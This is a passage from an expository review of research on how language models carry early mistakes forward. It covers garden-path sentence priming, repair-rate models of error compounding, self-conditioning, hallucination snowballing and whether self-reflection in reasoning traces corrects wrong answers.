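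Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2b yes-or-no questions, half with each answer, and examined how it produced its answers. It was right 70.9% of the time on sentences like the one about the deer and 83.3% on sentences like *The guitarist knew the song was too long*. The features behind these answers had only 0.2% and 0% overlap, respectively, with those that had predicted the next word. Many of the features behind the answers just promoted "yes" or "no", including one that responded to phrases like "Of course". Hanna and Mueller found no sign that Gemma was repairing its earlier grammatical analysis or building a new one, although they could not rule it out. A small model can apparently answer many of these questions correctly without anything resembling human reanalysis.

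### What trace length can show

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the visible chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. They gave it 114 pairs of sentences from the first study by Amouyal and colleagues, each with a garden-path version and an unambiguous version, and asked it about the misreading. Its chains of thought were usually about 200 to 300 tokens longer for the garden-path version.

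Traces also tended to be longer on sentences that people had found harder. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.54 between trace length and human accuracy for the garden-path sentences. It was −0.60 for the unambiguous sentences, where there was no misreading to revise. Trace length must therefore also reflect some other source of difficulty, perhaps how tempting it is to infer that the man hunted the deer.

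A longer reasoning trace may not mean that the model reanalyzed the sentence. DeepSeek-R1 repeated itself more on the garden-path sentences, but even on an unambiguous sentence it went back and forth over whether the verb had an object. It often kept reasoning after it had reached an answer. Marjanović and colleagues also tested sentences like *More girls graduated from high school last year than John did*, which sound fine at first but make no sense as a comparison. These lengthened the traces by more than 1,000 tokens on average, although they have no correct reading for the model to recover. To show reanalysis, researchers would need to find where in the trace the model adopts the object reading and where it replaces it.

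### Influence on later text

A model might also settle on the correct reading and still be influenced by the wrong one. Ding looked for this in 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, adapting the priming method that Van Gompel and colleagues had used with people. Each model read one sentence, the prime, and then began a new one about something else, such as *While the nurse washed the baby*. Ding compared two ways of continuing after *washed*:

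$$L = \log P(\textit{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\textit{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

A higher $L$ means that the model leans more towards making *the baby* the object of *washed*. The comparison used four primes.

| Label | Prime | Why the object reading arises or does not |
|---|---|---|
| GP | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | It arises, and *ran* rules it out |
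| CUE | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | The comma prevents it |
| NB | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | *Slept* cannot take an object |
| NC | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Both the comma and the verb prevent it |

Comparing GP with CUE alone would not be enough, because a model might copy the missing comma. Comparing GP with NB keeps the punctuation the same but changes the verb. Ding therefore subtracted one difference from another:

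$$A = (L_{\text{GP}} - L_{\text{NB}}) - (L_{\text{CUE}} - L_{\text{NC}})$$

The first bracket contains the effect of replacing *slept* with *hunted* when there is no comma, and the second contains the effect of the same replacement when there is one. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the effect that appears when the comma is absent and the verb also allows an object. Under those conditions, the model builds the object reading and then has to abandon it. Ding calls this remaining effect the residue.

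The residue averaged 0.72 nats (units of natural logarithm) across the 22 models in the main experiment, which means the garden path roughly doubled the odds of the object reading in the next sentence, compared with the controls. The effect was 76% as large as that of *While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods*, where the deer really is the object. It was positive in all 22 models, both in this experiment and on a separate set of sentences, where it was smaller, with a median of 0.36 nats.

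Ding also tested whether the residue came from copying the prime's punctuation. *While the man hunted they ran into the woods* has the same missing comma, but *they* cannot be the object of *hunted*. The garden path had a larger effect than this prime, by 0.47 nats on average, so copying the punctuation explains at most part of the residue. The words *hunted the deer* might also have an effect whatever their role in the sentence. In *While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods*, they produced a median of only 12% of the residue, but 45% in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B.

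The residue also appeared in freely written text. In 12 models, it raised the share of continuations with an object by an average of 5 percentage points. The simpler comparison used with people, GP against CUE, often gave the opposite result. This was because models copied the style of the prime and wrote their own garden-path sentences, which made up as many as 29% of the continuations. The people in the original study spoke their answers, so they could not create garden-path sentences by leaving out commas.

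### Where the abandoned reading persists

Ding used activation patching to find out which part of the prime carried the residue. This method replaces some of a model's internal states with states from another input. Ding replaced the states of *the deer* in the garden-path sentence with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is a subject from the start. Across nine models, this left 37% of the residue. Replacing the states of *ran into the woods* in the same way left 101%, or essentially all of it. In the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the states of *the deer* left 1%.

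When the replacement states came from another context in which the model had also taken *the deer* as an object, 70% to 111% of the residue survived in the seven models tested, so swapping the states does not by itself explain the loss. The model's later text therefore draws on the reading it formed when it first processed *the deer*, even though more recent words carry the corrected one. Slattery and colleagues similarly hold that both readings persist in people, but here the experimenter can locate them at different positions in the text.

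The words after the correction have the opposite effect, which Ding calls adaptation. It appears mainly in a different measure, the surprisal of *cried* in *While the nurse washed the baby cried*. The residue should make *cried* more surprising, because it favours reading *the baby* as the object of *washed*. But a garden-path prime also prepares the model for another sentence of the same kind, which makes *cried* less surprising. On average, the two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a difference of 0.05 nats.

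Patching separated two opposing contributions to the garden path's net effect on the surprisal of *cried*. Replacing the states of *the deer* made the net effect more negative in all nine models, while replacing those of *ran into the woods* made it more positive. Earlier results had also suggested that, in three models, adaptation was stronger when the disambiguating word was more surprising. Ding tested this by keeping the opening of a sentence fixed and varying only what came after *the deer*, and found that more surprising words produced more adaptation in those three models.

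The kind of repair also seems to matter. In *The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book*, the reader can repair the sentence while keeping *the solution* inside the phrase introduced by *forgot*, a kind of change that Sturt and Crocker expected to be easier. These sentences left a small residue but no detectable adaptation. Ding suggests that adaptation may occur only when the model has to undo an attachment. But even a real object after *forgot* had little effect on the test sentences, so the small residue is weak evidence of how thoroughly models repair this kind of sentence.

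### Statements that a later sentence corrects

Ding's test with the meeting that moved from Thursday to Monday is closer to what happens when a reasoning model catches a mistake. The old value continued to influence later predictions in eight of the nine models. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correction made the old value less likely than in the comparison texts. Corrections did reduce the old value's influence, which grew in all nine models when Ding blocked the answer from attending to the correcting sentence.

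In six models, the old value's pull on the answer remained when the answer could no longer attend directly to the old statement, but largely disappeared when nothing after the statement could attend to it. The old value reached the answer through later words in these models. In the other three, including Llama-3.1-70B, blocking the answer's direct access removed at least half of the pull. Ding also replaced the states of the old statement with states computed after the label *Mistake:*. This left most of the pull in place, contrary to the advance prediction.

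Another prediction failed too. Ding had a language model, Qwen3-32B, write contexts intended to strengthen the object reading, for instance by adding that the man had been tracking the deer since dawn. The plan required the model to expect an object more strongly in over 70% of the sentences, but this happened in only 48% to 64%, so the test was uninformative. Ding also chose the formula for the residue after looking at results from the first two models. The later experiments with new sentences are therefore better evidence than the original result. They support the existence of the residue more strongly than any particular explanation of what makes it larger.

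The residue is also distinct from wrong answers. The models Ding tested often answered that the man had hunted the deer, and did so more often when the ambiguous phrase was longer, as people do. But sentences that produced more of these errors did not produce more residue. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. A model can therefore answer correctly about a sentence and still carry the abandoned reading into its next sentence.

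None of these experiments tests long reasoning. In a long chain of thought, a model may notice an error only hundreds of steps after writing it, having already derived several other results from it. Ding did not measure whether an old value's influence fades over that many steps or grows as later steps repeat the value.

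## Theory: when an early error grows and when it fades

A long chain of thought has so many steps that even an accurate model will probably get some of them wrong. Whether the model still reaches the right answer depends on how often it makes mistakes and how often it recovers from them, but the best-known argument about long outputs is based only on the rate of mistakes.

### The compounding argument

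Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who also worked at Meta at the time, is the argument's most prominent advocate. In LeCun's lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), every token has some probability $e$ of taking the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is correct only if none of them does so. If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

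$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

The same formula applies to reasoning steps. With an error rate of 2% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. For 500 steps, it is about 0.004%. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Under this formula, a lower error rate can delay failure for a long time but can't prevent it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that success falls to 50% after $\ln(0.5)/\ln(1-e)$ steps. That is about 34 steps for an error rate of 2% per step, 69 for 1% and 693 for 0.1%.

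Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never recovers from an error. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun conceded that independence is "a very strong assumption" but still held that errors accumulate exponentially.

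What $e$ measures also depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. If a trace containing the correction "33, not 36" still counts as correct, then writing "36" in the baker's problem did not leave the set. In that case $e$ covers only mistakes the model never repairs, and it could be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes.

### Adding a repair rate

Miranda proposes testing the formula against a model with two states. After each step, the trace is either on track or off track. A trace that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and one that is off track returns with probability $r$. If $P_n$ is the chance of being on track after $n$ steps, then

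$$P_{n+1} = (1-e)P_n + r(1-P_n) = r + (1-e-r)P_n$$

This stops changing when $P_n$ equals $r/(e+r)$. Subtracting that value from both sides shows that the distance from it shrinks by a factor of $1-e-r$ at every step. A trace starts on track, so $P_0 = 1$ and the initial distance is $e/(e+r)$. Therefore

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

Setting $r$ to 0 gives LeCun's formula. If $e$ and $r$ are both 0.02, the result after 50 steps is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.96^{50}$, or about 56%. If $r$ is 0.3 instead, the second term is almost zero by then, leaving $0.3/0.32$, or about 94%.

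| Repair rate, with $e = 0.02$ | Average duration of an error | On track after 50 steps | On track after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.02 | 50 steps | 56% | 50% |
| 0.3 | About 3 steps | 94% | 94% |

With any constant repair rate above zero, the share of traces on track levels off as traces get longer, instead of falling towards zero. In the last row, 88% of traces would stay on track at any length even if the error rate doubled to 4%, whereas in the first row fewer than 1% would be on track after 500 steps even if the error rate halved to 1%.

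*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same equation for a model that repeatedly revises a whole answer. Each revision depends only on the latest answer, so treating the two rates as constant is reasonable. In a chain of thought, each step can depend on everything written so far, so either rate could change as the text grows.

### Why success rates alone cannot reveal repair

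The 56% in the table could arise without any repair. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its problems, and on the other half makes unrepairable mistakes at a rate of 4% per step. Its average success after $n$ steps is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.96^n$, the same curve as for $e = r = 0.02$. A success rate that levels off therefore doesn't prove that the model recovers.

A similar problem affects research on AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how often agents succeed at tasks that take people different amounts of time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that each agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. He withdrew this in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in favour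 of a failure rate that falls during a task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such curves cannot establish a falling failure rate, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curves. Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared opening steps every time. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. Accuracy can therefore be lower from the start of a longer task, even if no early error grows.

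### Errors that make later errors more likely

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for errors that feed on each other. If each earlier error adds an amount $c$ to the error rate, and the rate would otherwise be a constant $\bar q$, then the rate at step $t$ is roughly

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q$ and $c$ both at 0.02, the error rate rises from 2% at the first step to 5.3% at the fiftieth. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not fit it to data. The formula also fails after enough steps, because it gives a probability above 1.

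Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without written reasoning, all but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

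Sinha and colleagues scored each turn's addition separately, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new mistake. Accuracy per turn still declined. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but errors in those answers still lowered their accuracy.

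This is good evidence that errors can raise the error rate. We can infer little from it about the repair rate, because the scoring defined in the paper would also penalise a model that went back and restored the true total.

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models did not see their reasoning from previous turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. The result shows that fresh reasoning can keep earlier wrong answers from lowering a model's accuracy, but not that a model can recover from a wrong step in the trace it is still writing.

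Reasoning models are also less well protected when the context contains a full wrong solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | No wrong solution | One | Two |
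|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half. Most models did substantially worse even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. Repeated mistakes can add to the harm. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that performance dropped by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated mistakes in a conversation rose from one to five.

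A wrong solution might mislead a model just because its steps look relevant. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) largely avoids this problem with a task in which models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), so an earlier mistake has no bearing on which letter is correct next. The researchers corrupted or corrected letters that a model had already written and had it produce a later letter again. Corrupting letters hurt more than correcting them helped, and errors across the whole output mattered about twice as much as errors in the last ten letters.

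Length had a separate effect, but 95% of the resulting decline had occurred by about the 67th letter. If the error rate also levels off in reasoning and the repair rate stays above zero, self-conditioning would lower the long-run success rate but not drive it to zero.

### Steps that matter and steps that do not

In the baker's problem, writing "36" for "33" matters a great deal, while choosing "left" or "remaining" does not matter at all. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build their reply to LeCun on this difference. They divide an output of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which are easy to predict from the surrounding text:

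$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose that an output of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 2% error rate, and that the other tokens are always right. The chance of success is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. Spreading the same average error rate evenly over all 1,000 tokens also gives 67%, so concentrating errors at a few tokens doesn't by itself make long outputs more reliable. Their reliability depends on how the number of key tokens, $k$, grows with length. If an output of 2,000 tokens has 40 key tokens, the chance of success falls to 45%, but if it still has 20, the chance stays at 67%.

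Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$ and may stop growing. However, their main evidence is that roughly 5% to 10% of tokens are key. If that share stays the same in longer outputs, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$ and success still decays exponentially. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

Even an error at an important step may not affect the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models silently bypassed nearly half of the errors experimenters planted in their reasoning. By contrast, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines the distance between an output and a correct one so that later tokens can never reduce it. This definition suits tasks such as copying a document, where a wrong word stays wrong, better than it suits reasoning, where a trace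 can recover from an error.

### Whether repair gets harder

A constant repair rate implies that a model is as likely to fix an error after 100 steps as after one. Suppose instead that the chance of repair is 30% at the first step after an error and halves at each later step. The model then never repairs about 51% of its errors. If it has a 2% chance of making an error at each step, it is on track about 59% of the time after 50 steps and less than 1% of the time after 500. With a constant repair rate of 30%, it would be on track about 94% of the time at both lengths. Even a model that repairs many errors quickly is therefore likely to go off track in a very long trace if the remaining errors become permanent.

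The repair rate may fall because each result that a model derives from the 36 is another thing to correct, and because those results agree with one another, which could make the 36 look right. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from early wrong moves, while agents that looked ahead recovered consistently. But unlike a line of arithmetic, an agent's move can close off options.

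Building on an error can also expose it, as when a mistaken 34 leaves the baker with a fraction of a bag. In Maina-Kilaas and Levy's reading experiments, people who held a misreading for longer did not reliably find it harder to give up when a later word contradicted it. The repair rate could plausibly rise or fall with time, depending on the error.

### Practice at continuing from mistakes

Developers first train a language model to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it. Even when the model predicts a token wrongly, it makes its next prediction from the correct text, a method called teacher forcing. When the model later generates text, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias. For example, a model trained on many texts with correct subtractions has had plenty of practice continuing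 from a correct result and probably much less continuing from a wrong one.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this mismatch does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that it made generated text somewhat worse, but the gap did not widen as the preceding text grew longer. The paper suggests that models can partly recover on their own. It is weak evidence about arithmetic, though, because it tested much older models on the general quality, diversity and consistency of their writing, where one error seldom ruins the whole text.

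Another defence is that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any pattern of text, including mistakes followed by corrections. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that being able to represent a pattern does not ensure that a real model predicts it accurately. It also says the usual arguments about accumulating errors capture only part of the worry that such models cannot plan.

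Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning may occur because models have learned to continue a text in the manner it began, so a history full of errors makes more errors likely. That would explain why larger models were no less susceptible. Exposure bias may then be the wrong explanation, since it implies that models do badly after mistakes because mistakes are unfamiliar.

The mismatch should also be smaller in models trained with reinforcement learning, because they train on their own outputs, including their mistakes. Training on artificial mistakes may be a poor substitute. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that models trained this way were much worse at correcting errors they had made themselves.

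## What unaltered outputs show

Researchers can study recovery by letting a model work normally and examining the mistakes it makes. These mistakes are more realistic than planted errors, but researchers can't choose where they occur. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, which they are also less likely to solve, so it is difficult to tell how much harm an early mistake did.

### Answering before reasoning

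In the best-known early study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues looked for snowballing among hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, each question asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. In the second, each question asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. In the third, each question listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The correct answer was always no in the second and third sets.

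Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. That answer is a guess, because checking whether a number is prime or tracing a route takes more consecutive steps than a model can carry out before writing a single token. The guess then stays in the text, and the model goes on to explain it. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. Since 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 could only invent a factorization or take its answer back.

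Zhang and colleagues asked each model, in separate conversations, about the false claims in its explanations. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so many of the mistakes did not come simply from a lack of knowledge. But these checks covered only wrong claims, as Li's recognition test did, so a habit of answering "no" would have raised the scores. GPT-4 had answered "no" to three-quarters of the questions about primes, but it had answered "yes" to most of the other questions, which is evidence against a general habit.

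The researchers then added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, so that the models reasoned before answering. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Questions | ChatGPT, answer first | ChatGPT, reasoning first | GPT-4, answer first | GPT-4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 7.4 |
| Senators | 30.6 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 |
| Flights | 82.0 | 27.8 | 88.4 | 4.2 |

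Reasoning before answering prevented most of the mistakes, but it did not stop snowballing in the traces that still went wrong. ChatGPT got 139 flight questions wrong, and in 123 of them it made a claim that it could recognise as false when asked separately. In one trace, it wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then used the nonexistent flight in the next step. Reasoning models now reason before they answer by default, so the original yes-or-no failure is mostly of historical interest, but the failure in which one false reasoning step leads to another is still relevant.

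### Unsupported claims in long answers

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in long factual answers from newer open models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. A Claude model with web search split each answer into separate claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared the risk of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim with the risk after a supported one.

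The ratio between these risks rose steadily with model size, from 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model. These figures come only from answers that contained both kinds of claim, to reduce the influence of topics on which a model had no information. A model may still have good information about a person's early career and poor information about their later career, in which case unsupported claims will cluster without one causing the next.

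The ratio also grew partly because a risk can't exceed 100%. In the smallest model, the risk of an unsupported claim was 74% after a supported claim and 80% after an unsupported one. A risk of 74% can't increase by a factor of more than 1.35. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the risk went from 29% to 50%. Odds don't have this ceiling, and an unsupported claim multiplied the odds of another by about 1.4 in the smallest model, 2.3 in the next two sizes and 2.4 in the 8-billion-parameter model. By this measure, snowballing was weaker in the smallest model but hardly changed with size after that.

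Chakrabarti also argues more broadly that bigger language models are less reliable. This argument rests on how much the rate of unsupported claims rises between the start and end of an answer, as a proportion of the starting rate. The table gives the results for Qwen3 models on FActScore, a test in which models write short biographies.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Relative rise | Rise in log-odds |
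|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 98.6% | 1.6% | 0.72 |
| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 95.3% | 5.8% | 0.82 |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 92.2% | 38.7% | 1.78 |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 69.2% | 63.2% | 1.12 |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 35.9% | 127.2% | 1.09 |
| 32 billion | 13.8% | 45.5% | 229.6% | 1.65 |

The largest model has by far the steepest relative rise, but it makes fewer unsupported claims than the smallest one throughout. A rate that starts at 97% can barely rise. The last column avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the odds, and it shows no steady increase with size. On another test, LongFact++, the same measure rose from 0.40 in the smallest model to 1.14 in the largest, so larger models may deteriorate somewhat faster. That difference is less than threefold, compared with up to 39-fold on the relative measure. The results do not show that a smaller model would write a more accurate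 biography.

To explain the snowballing, Chakrabarti compares each model with a larger one, which the paper calls an oracle. Both models read the same text and assign a probability to each possible next token $x$. The disagreement about that token is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{oracle}}(x)$$

Suppose the model assigns a 50% chance to each of two birth years, 1942 and 1943, while the oracle assigns them 80% and 20%. Then $\delta$ is −0.47 for 1942 and 0.92 for 1943. Over the tokens the model might pick, $\delta$ has an average of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.69. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk" because the outcome depends on which token the sampling procedure picks.

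At the first unsupported claim in an answer, the model's uncertainty, its average disagreement with a larger "oracle" model, and the risk all jump. The model's uncertainty falls halfway back within one token, but the standard deviation of the disagreement takes three to five tokens to do the same. A monitor that used only the model's own probabilities would therefore show renewed confidence while disagreement with the oracle was still high. Because the oracle is also a language model, this disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a claim is false.

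Chakrabarti also steered models away from tokens with unusual values of $\delta$ during generation to reduce the risk, while holding the average disagreement fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This suggests more strongly than the clustering does that what a model writes after a mistake depends on avoidable choices. But the method uses the larger model at every step, so some of the improvement could come from the larger model's knowledge.

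Later claims can also be worse because a model has run out of facts it knows well. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people. About 94.5% of claims were supported in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. An unsupported claim slightly raised the chance that the next would be unsupported too, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no detectable link with claims further on. Accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of reliable facts is the main cause of the decline. This probably matters less in mathematics, where a model derives most of its later steps from what it has already written.

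### Where reasoning traces go wrong

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition problems to find where mathematical reasoning fails. They split each trace at its blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid. People checked the quality of these judgments. They defined a failure onset as a valid segment followed by an invalid one.

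More than 85% of failure onsets came in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid segment. The model's uncertainty spiked at the onset. The model then usually continued at length, with steps that followed sensibly from the mistake.

This pattern may mean that early steps are especially dangerous, but there are two other explanations. First, a mistake can lengthen the trace, which makes its relative position earlier. A mistake at segment 20 is halfway through a 40-segment trace, but it is in the first fifth if it makes the model ramble on to segment 100. Second, most first fatal errors could come early even if every step were equally risky. If each of 100 segments has a 6% chance of containing a fatal error, about 85% of the first fatal errors fall in the first 30 segments. Nearly every trace would fail at that rate, which doesn't match the model's record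 on the easier competition, but a mixture of easy and very hard problems could produce a similar pattern.

The study also provides little evidence about how often models recover, because Zhu and colleagues counted a segment as invalid only if its error prevented the model from reaching the correct answer. To test whether the failures were avoidable, they returned to the last valid segment and generated several new continuations. For just over 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer, so the model could have solved the problem from that point. For the rest, the model may have lacked the ability, or the samples may have missed a rare correct continuation.

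*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. An eight-disc solution takes 255 moves, but the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. With about ten discs, where a solution takes about 1,000 moves, it came within the first 100. The researchers cited these early errors as evidence that the models had not simply run out of space to write.

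*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one, since each move in this puzzle is trivial. When asked for a program that would print the moves, models of the same period solved the puzzle with 15 discs very accurately. They evidently knew the method, so their failures in writing out the moves do not show that they could not reason about the puzzle. An early first mistake is also not evidence of a special weakness at the start, because a model with a 2% chance of error on each move will make its first mistake, on average, at about the fiftieth move of a very long solution. The models in this dispute are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

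In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on a wrong path. They measured uncertainty at each token of the models' traces on tests of mathematics, science and coding. They then trained a classifier to predict wrong final answers from the uncertainty in the first 128 tokens, the first 256 and so on up to 2,048, and in the whole trace.

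Thoria and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In committed failure, the model commits to a wrong path early. They predict that the classifier will do best with only the early part of the trace, because the rest adds noise. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, and they predict that the classifier will do best with the whole trace. Of 23 combinations of model and test, they classed 14 as committed failure and 9 as persistent uncertainty. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23.

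That figure overstates the evidence. A combination counted as committed failure only if an early part of the trace beat the whole trace, so all 14 combinations in that category were bound to match the prediction. Of the other nine, six matched and three were too close to call. The early part's advantage was also small, averaging 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the 14 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

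If a model locks onto a wrong path, repeated attempts at the same question should often give the same wrong answer, and agreement between them should be a poor sign of correctness. Thoria and colleagues tested three models with 15 attempts at each question on a graduate-level science test. Agreement between attempts identified failures much better than uncertainty within a single trace, scoring about 0.78 against 0.42. This was true even for the model they had classed as showing committed failure. Some traces may well lock onto a wrong answer early, but uncertainty in the output is an indirect sign of this. Researchers can look for it more directly in a model's internal states.

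### Whether changes of course help

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider" partway through a trace, which looks like overt recovery. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) checked how often such reconsideration changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and used another model to mark every point where a trace reached a possible answer. They call the text between two successive answers a reflection.

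More than 90% of reflections ended in the same answer or another correct one, and for most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on the easier problems.

These figures understate how often models correct a wrong answer, since many reflections follow an answer that is already right. Kang and colleagues also counted only what happened after the first complete answer. If a model wrote 36 rolls in the baker's problem and changed it to 33 before working out the number of bags, their method would record a correct first answer and no correction.

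d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes anywhere in a trace. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama models and collected more than a million traces as training progressed. GPT-4o marked a trace as containing a shift if the model abandoned one strategy for another partway through, with an explicit cue such as "wait". An "Aha!" moment had to meet a stricter definition, under which the model had consistently failed the problem at earlier stages of training and had rarely shifted on it, and traces with a shift now did better than its traces overall.

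Only 6.31% of traces contained a shift, and fewer than 2% met the stricter definition. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was correct in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. The results differ when the three tasks are analyzed separately.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crossword clues | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
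| Mathematics problems | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Sliding-block puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

More than 80% of the shifts came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved whether it shifted or not. These puzzles account for much of the overall gap in accuracy. Shifts went with lower accuracy in mathematics but higher accuracy on the crossword clues. The detector would also miss any unannounced change of course, so these figures do not include silent recoveries.

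In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 much newer models on 400 rebuses, picture puzzles that encode a word or phrase through the shape, position or sound of what they show. Solving one often means giving up a first interpretation of a clue, so rebuses resemble garden paths more than arithmetic problems do. The researchers tracked which answers each model was considering, what evidence it used and how well that evidence fitted the answers. They counted a change as a substantive "Aha" only if something identifiable prompted the model to revise a central part of an existing interpretation and the model gave evidence for the revision.

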